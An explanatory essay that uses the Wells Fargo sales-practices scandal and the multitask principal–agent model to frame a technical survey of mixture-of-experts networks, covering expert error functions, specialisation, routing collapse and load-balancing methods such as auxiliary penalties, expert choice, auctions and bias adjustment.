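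The CFPB (2016) fined the bank $100 million, and the bank paid another $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and $50 million to Los Angeles. Its market value fell by about $7.8 billion after these settlements. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* describes the much larger 2020 settlement, which included $500 million for investors. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal case if the bank met the settlement's conditions for three years. The fees that customers paid on the suspect accounts were far smaller than these amounts.

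The fraud had little effect on the company-wide proxy, products per household. Consultants for Wells Fargo's directors recalculated it without the accounts that never received a deposit, the suspected cases of faked deposits and the suspect credit cards. The figure, then about 6, never changed by more than 0.04. Unused debit cards and other idle products inflated it more. Head office could therefore have studied its main measure every quarter without noticing the fraud.

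### Why head office learned of it late

Staff outside the division knew about the problem early. In 2002, investigators found that almost all the staff at a Colorado branch had been manipulating sales. In 2004, a manager in the bank's internal investigations group reported that such cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing sales goals, and noted that two similar banks had dismissed far fewer people after revising their incentive schemes. The report reached the chief auditor and a senior lawyer, among others, but there is no evidence that it went higher.

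Wells Fargo's directors put much of the blame on decentralisation. The division had its own risk and human resources staff, who reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt. The company's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could advise and persuade but not order changes. He also depended on the division's risk officer for information. When a regional head told Loughlin in 2012 that the sales goals were unrealistic, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him.

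Control staff at head office had more independence, but they tended to handle each case separately. Lawyers considered what lawsuits from dismissed employees might cost. The amount was small, since all such cases over a year and a half had settled for less than $1 million. Auditors checked whether the division caught and dismissed offenders, found that it did, and rated its controls "Effective". They also approved the bonus plans after reading the documents, without asking bankers how the plans worked in practice. The OCC (2016) criticised the auditors for never examining sales practices across the whole bank.

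Executives also misread the figures they had. In 2013, the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for sales violations, and took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving well. But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and the bank dismissed a new 1% every year, so the total share of offenders was higher.

In early 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the bank's sales practices, the board received its first warning that they were a major risk. In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee of 230 dismissals from one investigation. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations across the division in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, but someone had removed the overall percentage from the presentation. The directors say they learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the September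 2016 settlement.

That account may be too kind to the board. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the investigation only nominally independent and noted that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who ran it. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed for the investigation. The directors' evidence also shows that their audit committee had received papers mentioning sales misconduct since at least 2002, usually in long lists alongside embezzlement and expense fraud. However, the bank later admitted that the division's leaders had played down the problem to the board. Decentralisation seems to be a better explanation of why nobody outside the division could force a change than of why so few people there saw the need for one.

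### The multitask model

Economists had modeled this kind of failure long before the scandal. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose a banker divides effort between selling, which the bank can count, and service (finding out what customers need), which it cannot. Every two extra units of selling reduce service by one unit. A product has value only if it suits the customer, so let the value to the bank, before subtracting the banker's pay, be selling multiplied by service.

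| Sales bonus | Selling | Service | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weak | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Strong | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Very strong | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A weak bonus works better than a flat salary, but a strong one does not. With the strongest bonus, measured sales are three times as high as with no bonus, but those sales are worthless.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, pay rises in a straight line with measured output. If the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best bonus rate is

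b = (B1 − kB2) / (1 + rσ²c)

Here B1 is the value of a little more selling, B2 is the value of a little more service, and k is the amount of service lost for each extra unit of selling. The denominator accounts for risk, because luck affects a banker's variable pay. It includes the banker's dislike of risk (r), the random variation in sales (σ²) and the increase in the bonus rate needed to get one more unit of selling (c).

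If selling took nothing away from service, k would be zero and only risk would limit the bonus. The bonus should be lower the more selling takes away from service and the more service is worth. If kB2 is larger than B1, the bank should pay no sales bonus, even if it can count sales perfectly. This argument depends on people doing a reasonable amount of unmeasured work for a flat salary.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered how to divide tasks between jobs. An employer can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone on a flat salary, so that the incentives don't draw effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure.

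The model fits the basic situation at Wells Fargo well. The bank could count sales but could not measure whether customers needed what they bought, and it rewarded sales heavily. In 2004, Tolstedt wrote to Stumpf that a bank that paid its staff only for sales per day was "asking for trouble".

The model fits the fraud less well, because its banker neglects service but does not forge signatures. One could treat faking as a third task, which takes little effort and raises the sales count but has no value to the bank. A sales bonus would then draw effort into faking as well as selling. This version also explains why measuring service and account quality did not solve the bank's problem. Staff could fake both, and another measure helps only if it is harder to fake than the first.

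The small size of the bonuses is another difficulty for the model. Lawyers for Wells Fargo's directors reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had left after investigations. The employees often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. They may have preferred to seem frightened rather than greedy, and the lawyers did not choose the records at random. But other witnesses also described a fear of dismissal, and a few hundred dollars a quarter seems a weak reason to risk a job. The CFPB gave both sales goals and financial rewards as motives. The model can account for the fear of dismissal if "pay" includes anything that depends on measured sales, such as promotion or keeping one's job. On that reading, the incentive was very strong, and cutting the bonuses alone would have done little to weaken it.

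### Were the targets simply too high?

A simpler explanation is that counting sales was acceptable but the bank set the targets too high. Several of the division's regional leaders complained about this at the time. By about 2010, many people in the division thought staff could no longer meet the targets by selling things customers wanted. The executive in charge of the targets knew of the trade-off. In 2012 he repeated to Loughlin the investor Charlie Munger's saying that low goals lower performance and high goals increase cheating.

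The timing supports this explanation. The share of new checking and savings accounts that received a real deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet. The division then lowered its goals slightly, and the share rose above 95% by 2016. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell to 958 in the first quarter of 2016. Much of this improvement came while the bank was still paying staff for the number of products they sold. From 2008 onwards, the share of accounts with a deposit was always below the monthly average during the January campaigns, when targets were highest.

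But other things changed after 2013 besides the lower targets. The newspaper articles had appeared, the bank was monitoring sales more closely, and bankers' bonuses now depended partly on whether new accounts received deposits. Even the reduced targets for 2013 and 2014 were still out of reach. A lower target also weakens the incentive to sell, so the multitask model predicts some improvement too.

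High targets probably explain why so many people cheated, but cheating was rewarded because the bank counted products. A modest target might have prevented most of the forgery, but staff would still have had a reason to sell second checking accounts to people who didn't need them. Regional leaders asked for years to remove these accounts from the bonus plans, but Tolstedt didn't agree to a trial until 2016. Counting products also helped push the targets up. One senior manager explained the unattainable plan for 2013 by saying that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall" by the products-per-household figure.

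### What the bank changed

For years, the bank's main response was to train staff and dismiss offenders. In 2012, an internal team recommended that the division stop raising sales goals, abolish referral goals for tellers and consider changing the bonus plan. The division mostly adopted the team's ideas on training and monitoring instead.

The bank abolished product sales goals in its branches from 1 October 2016. It made more of branch workers' pay fixed and tied the rest to customer service and retention. It also began emailing customers soon after anyone opened an account in their name, and planned 15,000 to 20,000 checks a year, including visits by outsiders posing as customers. These checks separate selling from verification, much as Holmström and Milgrom's advice on job design would suggest. A banker can fake a deposit but would find it harder to stop a customer from noticing an unexpected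 account if the email reaches the right person.

Head office also took control of functions that the divisions had run. In 2016 it moved 4,100 risk employees into the central risk department, with another 1,100 due to follow in 2017, and made the divisions' human resources heads report to the centre. The board separated the roles of chairman and chief executive and took back or cancelled more than $180 million in executive pay.

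The Federal Reserve then restricted the growth of the whole company until it improved its governance and controls, and the company agreed to replace four directors (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). According to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026), the cap held the bank to its size at the end of 2017. Weak controls now held back every division, including those that had nothing to do with the branches.

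The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment of the bank's governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its 2018 action in March 2026, after concluding that the improvements were effective. Earlier, in its *Consent Order* (2022), the CFPB had found that the bank wrongly repossessed cars and wrongly refused to modify some mortgages. Because these were errors in managing loans, they reveal little about the effect of abolishing sales goals, but they show that the bank also had problems outside branch sales.

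The regulators' decisions are fairly good evidence that the bank's controls improved. They do not show how much each remedy contributed, because the bank changed its goals, pay, reporting lines and leaders at around the same time. The share of new accounts receiving deposits does not show this either, because it had already passed 95% by 2016 and had little room to rise further after the bank abolished the goals.

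## Modular networks: which error each module learns from

The designer of a modular neural network chooses which error each module learns from, much as a bank chooses what to reward its staff for. Such a network combines several expert networks with a gate, all of which receive the same input. Each expert produces its own answer, and the gate gives each expert a weight, with the weights adding up to one. In the simplest design, the system's answer is the weighted average of the experts' answers. For example, if two experts output 10 and 20 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the system outputs 13.

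The designer can train each expert on the error of the whole system's answer or on something closer to the expert's own error, and the choice affects whether the experts divide up the work.

Dividing a network into modules is meant to reduce interference. When one network has to learn several subtasks, adjusting it for one can undo what it has learned about another. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues wanted each case to go to one or a few experts, so that a mistake would change only those experts. They compared three error functions.

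### Three error functions

Let d be the target, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ the gate's weight for that expert. When the output is a single number, the error functions are:

- Blended error: (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)²
- Separate errors: Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²
- Mixture error: −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²)

Suppose the target is 1, the experts output 0.9 and 0.1, and the gate weights them equally. The table shows how strongly training pushes each output upwards, measured by the slope of the error with respect to that output.

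| Error function | Push on the expert at 0.9 | Push on the expert at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separate errors | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mixture error | 0.06 | 0.36 |

With the blended error, the system's answer is 0.5, and the shared gap of 0.5 pushes both experts equally. If the gate's weights stay the same, the experts' outputs end up at 1.4 and 0.6. Their average is then correct, but the expert that was nearly correct has gone well past the target to compensate for the other. If the gate later gave that expert a weight of 0.8, the system would output 1.24. Any change in one expert also changes the error that the others learn from. Jacobs and colleagues found that this coupling tends to produce solutions that use many experts for every case. Profit sharing similarly makes each manager's pay depend on how the others perform.

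With separate errors, each expert is pushed to close its own gap. Changes in the other expert can alter the gate's weights, and so the strength of the push, but not its direction. The gate also shifts weight towards any expert whose error is below the weighted average. Here the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81 and their average is 0.41, so the better expert gains weight. However, the push on the worse expert is nine times as strong, and it is towards a case the other expert already handles well.

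The mixture error corrects for this by giving each expert a share of responsibility for the case, based on how well the expert fits it. The better expert's fit is exp(−0.005), or 0.995, and the other's is exp(−0.405), or 0.667, so their shares are about 60% and 40%. The push on each expert equals its gap multiplied by its share.

The worse expert still gets the harder push in this example, though by a factor of six instead of nine. The two kinds of error differ much more when both experts are far from the target, as they often are early in training. With gaps of 2 and 3, the better expert takes 92% of the responsibility and gets a push of 1.85, while the worse expert gets 0.23. Separate errors would give pushes of 2 and 3. In general, if the weights are equal and every gap is greater than 1, the mixture error changes the best expert fastest, while separate errors change it slowest.

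The gate then moves its weights towards these shares. If the better expert's weight rises from 50% to 60%, its responsibility for the same case rises to 69%. This feedback helps experts specialise, but it can also leave some of them almost unused.

Jacobs and colleagues gave each part of the system a clearer signal to learn from by having the system choose between experts instead of averaging them. Both of their error measures are still objectives for the whole system. The sum of separate errors is the system's expected error when the gate picks one expert at random, using the weights as probabilities. The mixture error measures how unlikely the correct answer is if the gate picks an expert in this way and the answer then varies randomly around that expert's output.

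### Vowels and a robot arm

Jacobs and colleagues tested the mixture error on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. The networks trained on 50 of the speakers and had to identify each vowel from two of its resonant frequencies. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data to reach a set level of error, while single networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. Every system then classified 90% of the test cases correctly.

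At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise. They began to separate once small differences appeared between them. In one run with eight experts, one learned to tell apart a pair of similar vowels, two others shared the remaining pair, and the other five had weights of practically zero. Only two or three experts stayed active in any run. This did no harm on such a small task, but it means that a system can have far more experts than it uses.

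The speed advantage may not be general. *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, an informal modern re-run, did not reproduce it, though the mixture was more accurate on average than a single network of matched size. Nowlan and Hinton (1990), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, also found that mixtures did consistently better than a single network on new cases in a more complex vowel task. The information given to the gate strongly affected how the experts divided the task.

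In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1993) arranged the gates in a tree. The top gate divides weight between branches, lower gates divide it further, and the experts are at the ends of the branches. Training alternates between estimating each expert's responsibility for every case and refitting the experts and gates using those estimates.

A tree of 15 gates and 16 experts learned to predict how a simulated robot arm would move, reaching a relative error of 0.10 in 35 passes through the data. An ordinary network reached 0.09 but needed an average of about 5,500 passes, excluding the five of its ten runs that never reached a reasonable error. However, a gate near the top of a tree can give a branch almost no weight, and every expert in that branch then stops learning, including any that would have done well.

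*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) adapts the idea to language models by putting the experts into groups. It adds extra rewards or penalties, called auxiliary terms, to the main training error. One term spreads work between groups, and another encourages the router (the modern name for the gate) to concentrate on fewer experts for each token (a word or part of a word). After training on 58 billion tokens, the model used its experts 40% more evenly than OLMoE-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 5.6% lower.

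### Do modules trained together specialise?

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) studied this with artificial tasks in which they knew the correct division of work. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules, and each example was labeled with the rule that applied. For instance, the correct output for the input (1, 2) is 3 if the rule is addition and 2 if it is multiplication. The modular systems had as many modules as there were rules.

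The researchers trained about 20,000 models of four kinds. The first was a single network. In the second, the standard modular system, each module produced an answer and a confidence score, and the scores determined how much weight each answer received. In the third, the weights depended only on the rule label, so the rest of the input could not affect them. In the fourth, the researchers assigned one module to each rule themselves.

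Mittal and colleagues measured two kinds of failure. In collapse, some modules do little work. One measure of this is 1 − R × min p(m), where R is the number of modules and min p(m) is the least-used module's share of the work. In poor specialisation, modules do not keep to particular rules. One measure of this is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between modules and rules, or how much knowing the rule reveals about which module will act. Lower is better on both measures. The table applies them to four modules and four equally common rules.

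| How the modules divide the work | Collapse | Poor specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module works equally on every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles two rules, two handle one each, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

The middle row shows why equal use of modules is a poor proxy for specialisation. Mittal and colleagues also compared how each system used its modules with the closest perfect assignment of modules to rules, and checked whether a module was used less when its rule became rarer.

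The systems with the correct assignment built in performed best in most comparisons. Standard modular systems usually beat single networks, but often only by a small margin. They showed both collapse and poor specialisation, which worsened as the number of rules grew. Giving the gate only the rule label as input reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. The modular networks could have represented the perfect division of work, but training did not find it.

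Specialisation also mattered much less with only a few rules, when single networks did about as well or sometimes better. The researchers used unlimited data and did not tune the training settings for each model, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, also found that building a small network from separate modules did not guarantee that the modules would do different things. The modules specialised only when the task had features that could be meaningfully separated, and mainly when the network's resources were very limited. The degree of specialisation changed over time.

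### Specialisation in language models

Mixture-of-experts language models combine the outputs of the few experts selected for each token and learn from the error of the final prediction. This is closer to the blended error than to the two alternatives, although unselected experts don't contribute. Specialisation is harder to measure in these models because nobody has a list of the rules that the experts should divide between them.

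*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes routing specialisation (which tokens the router sends to an expert) from functional specialisation (which tokens the expert's output makes more likely). An expert scores zero if it processes different kinds of token in the same proportions as the average for its layer. Without this comparison, common words such as "the" would dominate every expert's profile.

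Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects, such as medicine or code, or mainly in particular words and grammatical patterns. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest that both sides are partly right. In six models, they scored the neurons, the small units inside each expert, by how much each contributed to the output, taking the router's weight into account. They then compared the top 6.25% for different samples of text. Two samples shared 58–74% of these neurons if they came from the same domain and 15–24% if they came from different domains, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

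Some of this overlap arises because text from one domain tends to go to the same experts. But the overlap was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher than random selection of neurons within those experts would produce. Individual experts served several domains, though the router favoured experts with more of a domain's specialised neurons. The expert may therefore be the wrong unit for measuring specialisation, even though the router sends work to experts.

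A more practical test is to remove most of the experts and see whether the rest can still do one kind of task. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that standard models fail this test. Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject reduced scores by about 10 percentage points, and keeping 12.5% reduced them by about 15.

Their alternative restricts all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts, such as 32 out of 128. The router selects the experts it weights most heavily on average across the document. Different documents can use different pools, so groups of experts for subjects such as maths can form without anyone labelling the text. With this method, keeping only 25% of the experts lowered performance by about 1 point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3.

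Wang and colleagues say the full model matches a standard one. It did slightly better on one of their five sets of tests and slightly worse on the other four. On school maths problems, for example, it scored 12.0 against the standard model's 13.9. That is a small loss if the aim is to run part of the model on its own, but the results don't show that stronger specialisation improves the whole.

### Making experts differ

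Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do report such an improvement in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-Based Language Models*. Their auxiliary loss term uses labels for each training text's domain, meaning its subject or source. It averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in each domain and penalises pairs of domains whose averages are too similar.

Suppose a model has two experts and its training data are half English prose and half maths. If half the tokens from each domain go to each expert, the load is even and both domains use the experts identically. If all the prose goes to one expert and all the maths to the other, the load is still even, but the domains use different experts. A penalty for uneven load is the same in both cases, whereas the new term favours the second.

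With 49 domain labels, the average score of a 15-billion-parameter model on seven tests rose from 35.59 to 36.65. With only three labels, it rose to 36.34. The score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 34.13 to 34.91 with 49 labels, but fell slightly to 33.98 with three. Training slowed by about 2% at most. Several of the scores were not far above the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. More encouragingly, the term also improved the models' prediction of text, their main training objective.

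To test whether the experts had specialised, Li and colleagues shuffled the router's assignments in one layer at a time and measured how much perplexity rose. Swapping interchangeable experts should raise it only slightly. In most layers, shuffling raised perplexity more in the models trained with the new term than in those trained without it, though a few layers accounted for most of the effect.

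### Matching the router to the experts

Even when experts differ from one another, a router can send them inputs they handle poorly, because it cannot inspect what each expert does well and has to learn this by trial and error. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a penalty for mismatches between the router's choices and the experts' abilities.

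The router stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each expert, and favours an expert when a token's vector points in a similar direction to the expert's. Lv and colleagues treat each stored vector as a typical token for its expert, add a little noise, and feed it into the first stage of every expert. Let M(i, j) be the strength of expert j's response to expert i's typical token. For any two different experts i and j, the penalty applies whenever M(i, j) or M(j, i) exceeds α × M(i, i), where α is between 0 and 1. Each expert should therefore respond to its own typical token more strongly than it responds to any other expert's, and more strongly than any other expert does.

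For example, if expert 1 responds to its own typical token with strength 10 and expert 2 responds to the same token with strength 12, the excess is 2 when α is 1 and 7 when α is 0.5. A lower α therefore forces the experts further apart.

The check needs only one typical token per expert, however much text the model processes, and added 0.2–0.8% overhead to training. An earlier method, which routed tokens based on the experts' responses, took 1.6 times as many training hours. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the penalty raised scores from 42.0 to 44.2 on AGI-Eval, a set of exam questions, and from 47.2 to 49.1 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

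Too much specialisation made performance worse. With 256 experts, the best α was 0.5, but with 64 it was 1, the loosest setting Lv and colleagues recommend starting with. They explain that each token needs a good combination of eight experts, which a small pool of narrow specialists may not contain.

Some matching between routers and experts arises without a special penalty. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that when a token goes to an expert, training adjusts both the router's vector for that expert and the expert's input weights along the direction of the token's vector. Both therefore build up a record of the same tokens. In three existing models, experts with higher router scores also responded more strongly.

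To test how much of routing this explains, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with a running average of the tokens each expert had received. Perplexity rose only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40, in a billion-parameter model. Performance fell most on rare tokens and on tokens that didn't clearly belong with those any one expert usually handled, which suggests that a learned router does more than keep averages.

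They also found that a common penalty for uneven load weakens the match because it adjusts every expert's router vector on every token, including tokens the expert never processes. The average similarity between router vectors was 0.57–0.63 with this penalty and 0.13–0.32 without it, where 1 means they point the same way. However, Lv and colleagues also trained with a load penalty, and the average similarity in their standard model was only 0.15, ignoring sign. Their coupling penalty still improved that model, so a router can be poorly matched to its experts even when its vectors are clearly distinct.

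## Mixture-of-experts language models: sharing out the tokens

A mixture-of-experts language model saves computation by running only a few of its experts on each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model uses only 49 billion of them, or about 3%, for each token. The router has to send each token to suitable experts while keeping all the experts in use. These aims conflict when the same few experts look best for most tokens.

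### One layer, step by step

Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts. A token reaches the layer as a vector u, and the router stores a vector eᵢ for each expert i. The layer then takes three steps:

1. It computes an affinity score for each expert, sᵢ = G(u·eᵢ), where G turns the product of the two vectors into a number between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the K experts with the highest scores.
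3. It runs those experts, multiplies each one's output by its score, and adds the results to u.

Suppose four experts score 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and K is 2. The layer runs experts 1 and 3, and its output is u + 0.7E₁(u) + 0.6E₃(u), where E₁(u) is the output of expert 1. Some models first rescale the two weights to add up to one, which gives about 0.54 and 0.46.

G is usually a sigmoid or a softmax. A sigmoid scores each expert separately, as in this example. A softmax makes all the experts' scores add up to one, so raising one score lowers the others.

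Experts 2 and 4 don't process this token, which saves computation. They also learn nothing from it. Training gives no direct sign of whether expert 2 would have handled the token better than expert 1.

### Routing collapse

At the start of training, all the experts are about equally bad, and small random differences decide which ones the router scores highest. Those experts receive more tokens, so they improve faster. The router then learns to score them even higher and sends them more tokens. Eventually, a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the others stay untrained, a state called *routing collapse*. The same feedback left most experts idle in the vowel experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, but it does more harm in a language model, which has to store all its experts but performs only as well as a much smaller model.

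Collapse can also happen late in training. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, collects examples from developers' reports. In preliminary runs of the model Laguna M.1, the experts began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, and the collapse spread through the first three expert layers until training failed.

Balancing the load helps prevent collapse during training, and it also makes better use of the hardware. Developers spread the experts of a large model over many chips, and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. If each chip holds one expert and the busiest expert receives 72% more than an even share of the tokens, that layer's experts take roughly 72% longer than they would with a balanced load, while most of the chips wait.

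Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert may accept. Tokens over the cap go to the next-best expert or are dropped, which means they skip the experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 training runs, found a small but consistent gain from never dropping tokens. Without a cap, however, an uneven load slows the chips down.

The two reasons for balance apply over different amounts of text. Every expert needs enough tokens to learn from, but only over the long run, so an expert could handle only maths and sit idle during a page of prose. The hardware needs the load to be even within the set of tokens the chips are processing at the same moment.

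### A penalty for uneven loads

The oldest common remedy adds an auxiliary term to the training error:

α Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is expert i's share of the tokens, scaled so that 1 is a fair share, and Pᵢ is its average score. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and sends each token to one of them. Four tokens arrive with these scores:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B | A's lead |
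|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

All four tokens go to A, so f is 2 for A and 0 for B. A's average score is 0.7125, so the penalty is 1.425α. With an even split, the penalty would be α.

The count fᵢ changes in jumps, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the scores. The penalty pushes A's score down by the same amount for every token, including token 1, which A suits far better than B. The error in predicting text may push A's score for token 1 up. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe this conflict in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained models with α at 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Low values led to collapse, and high values balanced the load but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. They considered 0.001 a reasonable compromise.

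The penalty also rewards only an even load, which is a poor proxy for specialisation, as the measures used by Mittal and colleagues show.

### Letting the experts choose

In expert choice, a method from 2022, the experts select tokens instead of the other way around. Each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, starting with those that score highest for it. In the example, A takes tokens 1 and 2, and B takes tokens 3 and 4. The load is perfectly even, and no penalty interferes with training.

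But a language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Suppose token 3 comes first in the sentence. A rejects it only because two later tokens score higher. If token 2 had scored 0.5 for A, A would have taken token 3 instead. So an early token's path carries information about later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict.

Wang and colleagues calculated how much information could leak in this way. If an average token uses K experts, a fraction R of the total, one layer can leak more than K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, R is 0.125 and the formula gives 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits. Nine such layers can leak more than 50 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits, so the leak could identify the next token.

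This is an upper limit on what a model could exploit, so they also looked for signs of the leak in training. They reduced the pool of tokens available to the experts from 8,192 to 512, which should make later tokens easier to exploit. The training error fell abnormally, by about 10%. When they shuffled the tokens before forming the pools, much of this improvement disappeared. The model had apparently been reducing its error by using the later tokens it was meant to predict. It couldn't do this when writing new text, because those tokens would not exist yet.

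### Assignment by auction

Another approach treats routing as an assignment problem, in which each expert takes a fixed number of tokens and the aim is to maximize the total affinity between tokens and their experts. BASE layers, which Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2021, solve this approximately with an auction algorithm. The algorithm raises a penalty, called a price, on each oversubscribed expert until some of its tokens score higher with other experts.

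In the four-token example, the auction only has to set A's price between 0.2 and 0.6 above B's. Tokens 3 and 4 then go to B, because their leads for A are at most 0.2, and tokens 1 and 2 stay with A.

Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, object that an auction takes many rounds and would have to run in every expert layer for every batch, the set of text used for one training update. The next layer can't start until the auction ends. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, says that neither BASE layers nor expert choice replaced ordinary top-K routing because assigning a whole batch jointly fits poorly with a model that generates one token at a time.

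The extra computation may not be prohibitive. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Sun, 2025) solves the assignment approximately in 2 to 14 rounds per layer. In a small model with 16 experts and four rounds, the busiest expert never exceeded its fair share by more than 17% in any batch, whereas with a penalty the worst excess was 152%. Using the rounds instead of the penalty also cut training from 4.6 hours to 4.0, because even loads saved more time than the rounds took, and lowered perplexity from 12.46 to 10.69. With 64 experts, perplexity fell only from 10.00 to 9.91, and only with 14 rounds.

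However, Sun's prices for a batch depend on all its tokens, so they may leak some information about later ones. They can leak much less than expert choice, because each layer has only one price per expert.

### Adjusting a bias

DeepSeek's method, which Wang and colleagues introduced, avoids both the penalty and the rounds. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router selects the K experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens each expert received. It lowers the bias by a fixed step u for experts above the average and raises it by u for those below.

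The next table applies this to the four tokens with u = 0.06, assuming the same tokens arrive in every batch with the same scores.

| | Bias of A | Bias of B | Tokens to A | Tokens to B | Total affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 2.85 |
| After one update | −0.06 | 0.06 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2.75 |
| After two updates | −0.12 | 0.12 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2.55 |

The first update gives B a bias advantage of 0.12, which exceeds token 4's lead of 0.10 for A, so token 4 moves to B. The second update raises the advantage to 0.24, and token 3 moves too. The loads are now equal, so the biases stop changing. Moving a token to B reduces total affinity by that token's lead for A, so this split loses 0.30, less than any other even split.

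The bias affects only which experts run. B's output on token 4 is still weighted by its original score of 0.45. No gradient passes through the bias, so it does not train the router to score token 1 wrongly. The drawback is that tokens 3 and 4 go to an expert with a lower original score.

The step size u affects how quickly the loads balance and whether they settle at all. With u = 0.001, the value that Wang and colleagues recommend, the example would need 101 updates. With u = 0.5, the first update would send all four tokens to B, the second would send them all back, and the loads would never settle. In real training, a step of 0.0001 was too slow at the start, and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later.

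Each update uses the previous batch, because using the current one would leak information about later tokens. Wang and colleagues compared the method with a penalty of α = 0.001 in models where each token used six of 64 experts, plus two that were always active. They measured balance by the maximal violation, which is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds its fair share, averaged over layers.

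| Model | Perplexity with penalty | Perplexity with bias | Maximal violation with penalty | Maximal violation with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.56 | 9.50 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion parameters | 7.97 | 7.92 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

Balance improved greatly, but perplexity fell by only about 0.6% in these models, which used a sigmoid for the scores. With a softmax, using the bias instead of the penalty still improved balance greatly, from 0.94 to 0.03, but perplexity hardly changed, from 9.604 to 9.599.

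### The bias as a price

Wang and colleagues presented the bias as a practical device. Han and Zhong show that it is a rough version of a standard method for assignment problems. Let γᵢₖ be the affinity between token i and expert k, and let xᵢₖ be 1 if the token goes to that expert and 0 otherwise. If T tokens each go to K of the E experts, an even load is L = KT/E tokens per expert. The ideal assignment maximises the total affinity Σ γᵢₖxᵢₖ, provided that each token goes to K experts and each expert receives L tokens.

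The standard method drops the second condition and charges for breaking it. It gives each expert a number pₖ, called a dual variable, and maximises

Σ (γᵢₖ + pₖ)xᵢₖ − L Σ pₖ

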